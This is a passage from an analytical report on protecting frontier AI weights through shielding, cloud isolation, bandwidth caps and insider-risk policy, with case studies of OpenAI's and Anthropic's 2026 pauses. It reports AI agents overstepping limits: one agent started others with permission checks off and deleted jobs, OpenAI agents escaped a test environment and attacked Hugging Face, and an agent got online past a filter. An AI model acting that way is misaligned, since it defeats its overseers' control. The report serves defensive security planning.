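Sun and colleagues consider large shielded areas too expensive for anyone but the military and a few similar users. MIRI's estimate is far lower, at $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the equipment at $4 million per rack. Much of the difference arises because Sun and colleagues had whole buildings and rooms in mind, while MIRI would put a sheet-metal box around each group of racks.

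MIRI's design also tolerates some leakage. Inside each box, a jammer emits random radio noise that drowns out any hidden signal, and the box keeps the noise from disturbing anything outside. If the noise is more than a million times as strong as the signal, even a band 1 gigahertz wide can carry very little:

10⁹ hertz × log₂(1 + 7 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1,000 bits per second

The design also runs cables through metal channels with at least two right-angle bends. Cooling water falls through open air inside a tank, because an unbroken column of water can carry sound and electrical signals.

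Power cables are the hardest to secure. Commercial TEMPEST filters still let through kilohertz frequencies, which may include the 200-hertz and 2-kilohertz signals that *Bit2Watt* used. MIRI estimates that hidden hardware could send up to 4.3 megabits per second through the 64 filtered power cables of one eight-rack group. Adding noise to the cables would cut this to tens of bits per second per cable. The filters are probably also the largest expense, though MIRI could not establish their mass-production cost.

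MIRI designed all this for inspectors who check whether a data center's owner is obeying an international agreement on AI. The owner has a lot to lose from being caught once, while a foreign spy may not. The inspectors can also accept a leak of a few kilobits per second, because that is of little use for secret training. At 5 kilobits per second, a 2-terabyte checkpoint would take about a century to leak, or six years after 16-fold compression, but a 256-bit key would take a twentieth of a second. A developer could therefore use this design to protect its weights, but would need other protection for its keys.

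The cost estimate comes from a three-week research project and leaves out guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden hardware could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment each time. MIRI recommends building and attacking a prototype before anyone relies on the design.

### Device bans and distance

Some defences cost much less. Guri recommends keeping smartwatches and similar devices out of sensitive areas and removing speakers and microphones, which servers rarely need, from the computers there. Choi and colleagues suggest that security teams log changes in USB power as well as file transfers. Ultrasound detectors are less attractive because motion sensors and industrial machinery can trigger false alarms.

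Distance helps against every channel, including slow magnetic signals that pass through metal shielding. A data center on a large rural site can have its fence several hundred metres from the servers, beyond the longest range in any of these experiments. A city office can't do that, and the SL5 Network may include offices. Researchers there work at screens connected by video cables, perhaps with strangers on the other side of the wall. They may not have the weights on their computers, but they have passwords and research ideas, so these offices may need radio shielding more urgently than the data center.

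## How much isolation can a lab get on rented cloud infrastructure?

A lab needs to control the building to shield racks or move fences, but most frontier labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A tenant can cut its cluster off from the internet and from other customers, but usually not from the provider. Two kinds of cloud come close to an air gap, but one is reserved for governments and the other has no documented installation at frontier scale.

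### Who controls what

The lab controls what happens inside its own account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April, in which the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and retired shared internal services. Its February 2026 risk report also describes rules that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter and reject sensitive requests from unapproved locations, even when the password is valid.

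The provider's software enforces some of these rules. The storage rule, for example, uses what Anthropic calls "cloud-native policy enforcement", so it works only as long as the provider's control plane does. Everything beneath that software also belongs to the provider.

| Part of the cluster | What the lab can do | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and guards | Negotiate conditions in the contract | Runs them, or hires another company to |
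| Servers, network cards and firmware | Choose the type of machine | Installs, updates and replaces them |
| Management network | Usually nothing | Uses it to control every server |
| Control plane | Send commands and set permissions | Writes and runs the software |
| Logins and encryption keys | Decide who gets access, and sometimes keep keys elsewhere | Runs the login and key services |
| Training code and weights | Control them fully | Stores and processes them |

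Even a good provider cannot protect a lab from its own mistakes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's second risk report, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. The lab's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the lab found out only from the damage. The deletions would have looked to the provider like ordinary commands from a customer.

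AWS servers use the Nitro System, a set of dedicated cards and chips that handle networking, storage and security separately from the main processor. AWS says its staff have no way to log in to these servers, read a customer's memory, or read data on encrypted disks. In a post on AI sovereignty, it says the same of machines with AI accelerators and adds that NCC Group, an independent security firm, has validated the design.

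Removing the login from AWS's Nitro cards should stop a curious or bribed technician who has only the usual tools. It offers less protection against someone who can change Nitro itself, because AWS also writes and installs the cards' software. A review of the design cannot show that every card runs the reviewed version, and a skilled team could still attack the hardware directly. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and lets the customer check what software a machine is running, would reduce the trust a lab has to place in its provider.

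### Why a tenant's air gap stops at the provider

A lab can cut its rented training cluster off from the internet by deleting every internet route from the cluster's network. But the cloud provider's control plane is still reachable over the internet, because the lab's engineers use it to rent and configure machines. Anyone who takes over an account with the right permissions, or the provider's login system, can use the control plane to restore those routes.

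The provider's management network still reaches every server, often from an operations center in another city. It carries firmware updates in, and fault reports and billing data out. The lab cannot see most of this traffic, and a bandwidth cap set in the lab's own account does not limit it.

Weights can leave the building while a cloud service is working normally. Cloud object storage usually keeps copies in several buildings so that a fire in one does not destroy the data. A lab that saves a checkpoint there therefore sends 2 terabytes of weights to other sites without anyone deciding to. To prevent this, the lab has to choose storage that keeps the data at one site and accept a higher risk of losing the checkpoint.

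A tenant's air gap is a logical boundary with stricter rules. To create a real air gap, the provider would also have to disconnect its own systems and find another way to repair, update and bill for the machines.

### Five options, from weakest to strongest

| Option | What it cuts off | Who still has access | Documented AI hardware | Cost in services and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private network in a shared region | The internet and other tenants, by software rules | Provider's staff and control plane | Whatever the region offers | Almost none |
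| Dedicated machines | Also, other tenants on the same server | The same | Whatever the region offers as whole servers | Little beyond the price |
| Whole building for one tenant | Also, other tenants in the building | The same, plus any separate building owner | Nearly 500,000 chips over several sites | Some services stay outside the building |
| Disconnected government region | The public internet | Provider's cleared staff and users on government networks | Up to 1.3 gigawatts planned, partly in connected regions | New products can arrive late |
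| Air-gapped cloud on the customer's site | The internet and the provider's cloud | Whoever maintains the racks | Up to hundreds of racks | Fixed choice of hardware, and updates by hand |

**Private networks and dedicated machines.** OpenAI's research clusters on Azure in 2024 used a private network in a shared cloud. This setup lets a lab keep the full range of cloud services and automatic updates, but the lab relies on the provider to keep customers apart on the cables, storage systems and control plane they share.

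A dedicated machine runs only one customer's programs, so an attacker who breaks out of a container finds no other customer's data on that server. This adds limited isolation for training because the largest accelerator rentals normally take up a whole server anyway, and different customers' dedicated servers can still share all the infrastructure between them.

Renting **a whole building** is the option with the best evidence at frontier scale. Amazon announced in October 2025 that Project Rainier, a group of data centers whose chips Anthropic uses, was running with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 accelerators. A tenant this large can bargain for its own fence, guards and cameras, technicians who work nowhere else, and a separate fibre connection. No other customer's equipment needs to be in the building. But the provider's control plane and management network are still there, and a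 lease can involve additional companies. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, for example, Crusoe developed the buildings and Oracle runs the computers.

AWS also installs and manages equipment at sites where the customer provides the space and power. AWS (2025) introduced this service, called "AI Factories", in December 2025 and promised "complete separation and operating independence". The sites are less separate than that. According to AWS's own answers to customers' questions, each site connects to a parent AWS region over the company's global network, customers control it through that region's normal web console, and only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure.

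AWS calls these deployments "physically isolated", which fairly describes the racks but not their network. Training and inference stay inside the site unless the customer chooses to use services in the region. These include the standard version of Amazon's S3 storage, so a lab would have to make sure its checkpoints went to the on-site version. AWS can also require local staff to have a particular nationality or security clearance, and it lets customers keep encryption keys outside its cloud. The sites support several generations of Trainium and Nvidia chips, with networking across "thousands of accelerators", but AWS gives no maximum size.

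Providers often sell such products as "sovereign", a term that covers where data is stored, who can access it and whether a service can keep running independently. A government may care most about which country's courts and citizens control its data. A cloud can meet all of these requirements while connected to the internet.

Cloud companies also run whole regions on classified government networks, disconnected from the public internet. AWS opened its first for US intelligence agencies in 2014. These regions need their own login systems, storage, monitoring and copies of the provider's software, which shows that a large cloud can work without its usual connections. An intruder on the internet has no direct route in, but the regions are not strictly air-gapped, because users reach them over government networks from many places.

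The best public evidence of the drawbacks of isolation for an AI developer comes from Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Gov ran in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from an accredited network. The most capable version was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while commercial customers already had Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Some of the lag may come from extra training and government approval rather than isolation. Anthropic also did not monitor how people used the model there.

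This is evidence about running finished models. Training one would take far more hardware, which Amazon now plans to build. In November 2025 it announced up to $50 billion of investment and almost 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity for the US government, spread across its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, a government region that is connected to the internet. At roughly 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and the rest of the server, the total would support:

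1.3 × 10⁹ watts ÷ 2,000 watts ≈ 650,000 accelerators

That would be enough for a frontier training cluster if most of it were in one place and one region. But a private lab cannot simply rent space in a classified region for its own commercial model. It would need a government partner or a provider willing to build a similar region for a single company. Some labs now spend enough on computing to make the second option plausible, although no provider has publicly offered it.

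Google sells the closest thing to a complete air gap. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes a version that needs no connection to Google or the internet for management and is designed to stay disconnected permanently. The racks and control plane are both in the customer's building, so nobody can reopen the network boundary from an outside web console.

Google can still influence the system because it supplies the hardware and writes the software. Someone has to carry in updates and replace broken parts, so an attacker who compromised an update before delivery could get malicious code inside, much as Stuxnet got into Natanz.

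Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, announced support for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and up to 6 petabytes of object storage per zone, six times the earlier limit. Storage would not be the main obstacle for a text model, since 6 petabytes can hold 3,000 copies of a 2-terabyte checkpoint. The number of accelerators is a bigger problem. Shirodkar (2025) wrote that the product line, including its connected version, scales from one server to "hundreds of racks". If a site had 500 racks, each with four servers of eight chips, it would hold:

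500 racks × 4 servers × 8 chips = 16,000 accelerators

Frontier clusters can have hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Denser racks would bring the air-gapped version closer to that size, but Google's announcement presents the new machines mainly as a way to run models and doesn't describe a large training run on them. It also lists only Nvidia accelerators, so a lab whose training code depends on Google's own TPU chips would have to adapt it. A lab that already owns accelerators could not just add them, because the air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies.

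A smaller installation could still be useful for storing finished weights, fine-tuning or studying model internals. In 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave storing weights on a "single-purpose, isolated network" as an example of a temporary measure for a model that needed stronger security than the company could immediately provide. The main training run could then stay in a large connected building, but its newest checkpoint would still be exposed to the provider.

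### When the provider is the weak point

In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading US officials' email on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. According to a 2024 report by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, the hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's login system used such keys to sign the tokens that prove who a user is, so the hackers could create their own tokens. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for government and business mailboxes too.

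The hackers reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. No ordinary customer setting would have stopped them. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers did and had written its own alert. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

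The hackers used the forged passes to open mailboxes, so the case does not show that they could have taken over a customer's training cluster. But cloud accounts depend on similar login systems, and an intruder with a forged administrator's pass could change a lab's network rules. The lab's own password rules would not stop the intruder, who would never have to log in.

Security researchers have also found flaws that let one customer reach another. In 2021 the security company Wiz showed that users of a Microsoft cloud database service could obtain the keys to other customers' databases. In 2024 and 2025 it reported flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to accelerators. Using these flaws, a malicious container could escape, take control of the server and access any other customer's data on it. Eclypsium, another security company, reported in 2019 that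 IBM's cloud had passed a rented server to its next customer without removing the previous customer's changes to the management controller's firmware.

The companies fixed these flaws, and the researchers knew of no earlier attacks that used them, but the cases help in comparing the options. A dedicated server protects a lab from a neighbour's malicious container, but not from firmware left by an earlier tenant. A building with new equipment and no other customers protects against both. Unlike either of these options, a disconnected region with separate systems protects against a flaw in a login system or database that the provider shares among all its customers.

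### Does Anthropic's standard cover its providers' staff?

If a provider's own staff or executives wanted to steal the weights, would a lab's security promises cover that? In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of breaking such a promise. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

1. Anthropic had committed to protecting its weights from corporate espionage teams.
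2. It sent those weights to many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers to serve customers.
3. An executive at one of these companies could give its own team almost unlimited physical access, for example by altering entry logs or redirecting a new Claude server to a machine under the team's control.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty.

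The policy's wording partly supports him. The version then in force listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers it covered. A footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. According to Anthropic (2026), the footnote dated from May 2025, and the earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic did not specify whether an insider had to work for the company. Another clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment.

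Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud. According to Habryka, Clinton then told him by email that the May change dealt with the concern. Another Anthropic employee, Holden Karnofsky, argued that the scenario was outside the policy's scope and cited a US government definition under which insiders need not be employees. He also doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft.

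Habryka objected that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky clarified that he had meant people with *authorised* access to the weights, and said he was not sure why the footnote referred to systems. On that narrower reading, Anthropic still promised to stop theft by a technician or executive who can reach the machines but has no permission to access the weights. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but was not confident, and Habryka thought they could probably do it.

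Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording. Few readers would expect "insider" to include another company's executives, and Karnofsky's clarification brought most of the disputed people back into scope. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on protections it has not published. AWS's claims about Nitro support Anthropic's position, but they give the least assurance against a determined effort by AWS itself.

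The risk that a provider's executives would order a theft is probably small. Habryka himself estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Discovery would badly damage the company's cloud business, and both Amazon and Google have large investments in Anthropic. A foreign state that recruits a provider's employee has less to lose, and the policy excluded state-compromised insiders, whoever employed them.

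The later documents do not settle the argument. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but its risk report that month still excluded insiders with access to "systems that process model weights" and did not specify whether cloud staff counted. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the August report left sophisticated insiders and states using new exploits out of scope, and added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. Habryka's argument was about machines that serve customers. A training cluster occupies fewer buildings, so it is easier to watch, but its provider has the same physical access.

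### Several providers, several boundaries

Labs increasingly spread their work over several clouds. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and OpenAI has signed contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic warned in its August report that new computing capacity gives attackers more ways in because security varies among providers.

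A lab that uses more than one cloud has to rebuild each boundary on each of them, because they work differently. On AWS, the basic firewall rules attached to a machine can only permit traffic, while Google's can permit or deny it in an order the customer sets, so an engineer can easily leave a gap when translating a policy from one to the other. Each provider also has its own login system, storage rules and log format, so the security team has to learn all of them and combine the results.

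Extra boundaries around separate copies of the weights do not strengthen one another as layers around a single copy can. Suppose, for illustration, that three providers each hold a full copy and each boundary has an independent 1% chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

Moving checkpoints between clouds also adds outbound network connections with enough capacity to transfer the model weights. The work takes people away from other projects too. During its 2026 security drive, Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, partly because its infrastructure was growing quickly.

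A lab can limit the problem by keeping its most valuable weights with one provider, in the best-isolated buildings it can rent, and sending less sensitive work elsewhere. Preparing training data and testing ideas on small models, for example, do not require a copy of the flagship model. The lab loses some of the flexibility and bargaining power that led it to use several providers, and the arrangement becomes impractical if no single provider has enough accelerators for the main training run.

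## Which measures can be in place within months?

A lab can block internet access for the models on a rented cluster within weeks, and can restrict the rest of the cluster's outbound traffic within a few months. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their networks in 2026, and the pauses and delays they reported lasted from 11 days to at least six weeks. A full air gap takes years because it needs buildings, chips and vetted staff that a lab can't get quickly.

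| Developer | What it did in 2026 | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning while it strengthened its research environments | Two weeks, between 19 July and 18 August |
| OpenAI | Moved work on its Astra model into stricter environments | Unfinished on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Paused its most capable models to close a gap in its internet filter and test for others | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
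| OpenAI | Replaced the live web with stored pages in frontier training | Announced in October, three months after the July incident |
| Anthropic | Delayed its next pretraining run to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer, OpenAI paused part of its development over safety for the first time. Its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and on 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's safety policy called for a pause at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

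The August requirements included stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and new network controls. OpenAI designed the network controls so that an intruder can't reach the internet or another internal network just by taking over one job or supporting service. In the earlier breakouts, compromising a single package service was enough.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, but the security work took longer. On 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold, though partly because the company wanted more evidence that the model would behave well. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays".

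OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, so a lab with 50,000 accelerators running monitored models would need about 10,000 more. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the job.

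An hour is fast for a human response but slow compared with a modern network. A 10-gigabit link can carry a 2-terabyte checkpoint in 27 minutes, before the first alert is due. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, a thief could take only 4.5 gigabytes in an hour. A lab that introduces monitoring without a bandwidth cap may detect a theft promptly but still too late to stop it.

The September pause began with a much smaller problem, the gap in DNS filtering. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS, OpenAI planned to keep the pause in place until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for others. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October in offline environments. Correcting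 one filter rule probably doesn't take 11 days, so testing may have taken up most of the pause.

On 23 October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now work with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI already had this method in September, when an agent that was supposed to be using a stored copy got online. A lab without a stored copy would first have to collect and store the pages, then adapt its search tasks to them.

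This change cut the models off from the internet, but the cluster is not air-gapped because it still has connections for logins, data, code and checkpoints, and for the cloud provider if the lab rents the cluster. The change makes it harder for a model to get out, but does little to stop a thief with an engineer's stolen password.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has tightened its boundary in stages, with preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025 and a default block on outbound traffic in 2026. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported on 1 September that the company had paused some of its training. The company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

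On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, with the start of pretraining, the first major stage of training, for the company's next model moved from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build and run stronger models to other projects, including alignment. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

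*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is about pretraining. Separately, Anthropic held back new frontier models from general release until it could improve its filters against misuse.

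Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing gave protection against weight theft as the reason for a delay of more than a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). But Amodei gave both security and alignment as the main reasons. The six-week delay is therefore weak evidence of how long any one control takes to install, and better evidence of how much time a leading lab is willing to give up.

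Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But the daily inconvenience of isolation can delay a lab more than installing it does. If working behind a stricter boundary slows research by 10%, the lab loses another six weeks of progress every 60 weeks (about 14 months).

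A lab can avoid some disruption by scheduling its network changes between two major training runs. Anthropic postponed a run that had not started, so its accelerators could do other work in the meantime, whereas OpenAI had to stop work in progress.

### What the six-month target assumes

The SL5 Task Force aims for a lab to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, assuming the lab has already done the slow preparation. The target date is 2028 or 2029. To operate at SL5 by the end of 2028, a lab would have to decide by mid-2028, with its buildings and hardware nearly ready. From December 2026, that leaves about 18 months for preparation that Thiergart and colleagues say a lab must plan years in advance.

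The target is also untested, because no lab has activated SL5. The current draft of the standard covers only the measures with long lead times. Later versions will add many more controls by building on a US Defense Department baseline for classified cloud systems. A lab would have to put these controls in place beforehand or fit them into the same six months.

Secure buildings take a long time to build because the requirements affect the choice of site and the layout as well as the locks. For example, every pipe, duct and cable must pass through the walls without leaving a gap. Guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is outside an approved safe, or within 15 if it is locked inside one. Running servers can't be kept in a safe, so the five-minute rule would presumably apply, and a remote site would need guards on the premises.

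Thiergart and colleagues want builders to install radio shielding during construction as far as practicable. To add it to a finished data hall, workers would have to fit metal around equipment already connected to power, cooling and fibre. They might have to shut down racks, and any gap they missed could let signals out.

A lab has even less control over the chips. Security features take accelerator makers years to develop, and a lab can influence them only while the maker is still planning the chip's architecture. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, whereas SL5 would require the accelerator itself to control both. Commercial chipmakers also don't design against physical attacks. A lab that buys accelerators now will probably have these gaps for several years.

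**Organisational capability** takes time because a lab must find people, vet them and keep monitoring them. At the two strictest of the standard's five vetting levels, investigators interview both the candidate and referees. Some staff also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The rules on monitoring employees differ between countries, so the lab needs legal advice in each one. If two fully vetted people have to be in a secure zone around the clock, each zone needs at least nine:

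2 people × 168 hours per week ÷ 40 hours per person = 8.4

That leaves out holidays, illness and the extra people needed to escort technicians. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting is enough against the most capable states. If a lab needs the government's help, its schedule will depend partly on officials, and perhaps on new laws.

### Why data centers built now are hard to convert

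Companies are building AI data centers faster than ever, and IAPS warned that these sites are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. The large US operators increased spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024 and planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year after that. Many of the new sites will be outside the West because of limits on energy and permits, and IAPS expects these to be especially vulnerable.

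IAPS argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some can't be added later. A lab can change firewall rules, cap bandwidth or ban removable drives in a working data center, but it can't move the building further from a public road. Replacing every accelerator with a more secure model could cost almost as much as a new cluster.

Responsibility is also divided, since the builder chooses the walls, the chipmaker designs the accelerators, the cloud provider runs the management network and the lab owns the weights. An operator asked to add shielding after the building opens would pay for the work and lose computing time, while much of the benefit would go to the lab and the wider public. IAPS similarly expects private companies to underinvest because they don't bear all the harm that a breach causes.

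IAPS recommends phasing in a security standard, starting with current best practice and later adding measures against attacks by advanced states. This suits existing buildings, which can meet the early phases even if they can never meet the last. Operators of buildings still being designed would need to know the later requirements now.

### A schedule for two rented clusters

This schedule is the author's estimate. The times for the first two steps are based on how long OpenAI and Anthropic took, and the evidence for the last two is much weaker.

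Suppose a lab rents two clusters from one cloud provider. It trains its flagship model on the first, which has its own building. It uses the second, in a region shared with other customers, for smaller experiments. At the start, both clusters hold copies of the flagship's weights and can reach the internet.

| By | Step | What it depends on | What stops working | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
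| One month | Block outbound traffic by default on both clusters | A list of current outbound traffic, and stored copies of packages and web pages | Live web tools, downloads during jobs and uploads to outside services | Heads of research and security |
| Three months | Keep flagship weights only on the training cluster, move untrusted code off it, and cap its outbound traffic in software | Small, mostly text outputs, and a pause of about two weeks | Routine copying of checkpoints, and experiments on the flagship elsewhere | Chief executive, research teams and the team that serves customers |
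| Six months | Add a physical limit on outbound traffic and isolate the building's management network | A new contract, and equipment and spare parts on site | Some cloud services, remote repair and automatic updates | Cloud provider, building owner and hardware suppliers |
| Two years | Move flagship training to an air-gapped network in a purpose-built site | A site, power, chips and vetted staff, all planned from the first month | Home working, public access to models on that network, and ordinary training across several sites | Board, investors, builders, permit authorities and affected staff |

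As a first step, the lab can restrict outbound traffic from its own account within a month, without the provider's permission. Engineers would record the traffic for two weeks, decide which connections to keep and block the rest. Two weeks of records will miss some monthly jobs, which will fail after the change. Every exception should expire automatically, so that urgent exceptions granted in the first month don't leave permanent gaps in the boundary.

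At three months, the main gain comes from having fewer copies of the weights to protect. Researchers who used the flagship model on the second cluster would have to move their work or switch to a smaller model. The two-week pause, modelled on OpenAI's, would give engineers time to move jobs and test the new boundary by attacking it before anyone relies on it.

The software cap could start at 10 megabits per second, which still leaves plenty of room for text:

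1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 18.5 days

A checkpoint compressed 16-fold would take 28 hours to send, so the security team has to answer alarms at weekends and the automatic shutdown has to work. In September, OpenAI's shutdown failed and its agent ran for about two and three-quarter hours in all. In that time, an intruder limited by this cap could send about 12 gigabytes, a tenth of the compressed checkpoint.

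The lab also needs a separate way to get finished models to its customers. It could open a fast link for each transfer, with two people's approval, and close it afterwards. At 10 gigabits per second, the link would be open for about half an hour. That is long enough for a thief to send a second copy, so the lab should count the bytes sent and check the destination.

The six-month step is the first that the lab can't take alone. A physical limit on the lab's own link doesn't cover the provider's management network, so the provider would also have to isolate that network and keep technicians and spare parts on site. The provider might refuse, or agree only for a very large customer.

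The lab should therefore ask the provider in the first month. If the provider refuses, the lab can stay at the three-month stage and keep finished weights in a small disconnected installation. If the provider agrees, the lab could lower the cap to 1 megabit per second, so that even a compressed checkpoint would take almost 12 days to steal.

The **two-year** estimate is the least certain. A lab that starts in December 2026 would finish in December 2028, within the Task Force's target period, but a delay in permits, power or chip deliveries could easily add another year. The site might still fall short of SL5, since the accelerators may lack the security features the standard requires. The lab has to commit money to the site before it knows whether the first three steps have worked.

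The steps also overlap. The first month's traffic list shows which traffic the physical limit must allow at six months, and the stored packages and web pages can later move inside the air gap. Choosing a site, ordering chips and vetting staff need their own teams from the start.

### Does quick isolation help or distract?

The argument for quick, partial isolation is that labs already have weights worth stealing. Until a boundary is in place, an attacker can copy them, and moving the next model to a more secure facility would not undo the theft. Early measures also leave the lab with fewer connections to check when it designs stronger isolation.

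Critics can argue that these measures take too much effort. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects in November, and only a lab with many skilled engineers could do the same. If a lab uses its few security specialists to maintain allowlists, nobody may be left to negotiate with chipmakers or plan a secure site. Critics can also argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data center creates false confidence, because the controls may do little against a state that can recruit one of the provider's technicians.

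OpenAI's September incident is an example of false confidence, because the company's safety case relied on an internet block that had a gap. The harm was small, but a lab that trusts a flawed block might train a more dangerous model behind it than it would without one.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of theft is 1% a month on an open cluster and 0.1% a month in a secure building due after two years. Quick isolation is in place after three months, and halves the risk for the remaining 21:

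21 months × 0.5 percentage points = 10.5 percentage points

If the quick work delays the building, each month of delay adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, the difference between 0.5% and 0.1%. The delay would have to exceed two years to cancel the benefit of the quick work. But if quick isolation cuts the risk by only a tenth, its benefit is 2.1 points and each month of delay adds 0.8, so a delay of less than three months would cancel the benefit.

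The value of quick isolation depends on the attacker. It could plausibly halve the risk from criminals and people with stolen passwords, who depend on the connections it closes, but it may reduce the risk from a top-priority state operation by less than a tenth. A lab worried mainly about criminals should start with quick isolation even if it slows other plans. If the main worry is states, the lab should start only if separate staff and money keep the secure building on schedule.

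A lab can control false confidence more easily than lost effort, because it can decide how much to trust an untested boundary. OpenAI sensibly required its testers to attack the repaired system as a condition for resuming work in September. A lab could apply the same rule before every riskier training run and assume the boundary doesn't work until its testers have tried and failed to get out.
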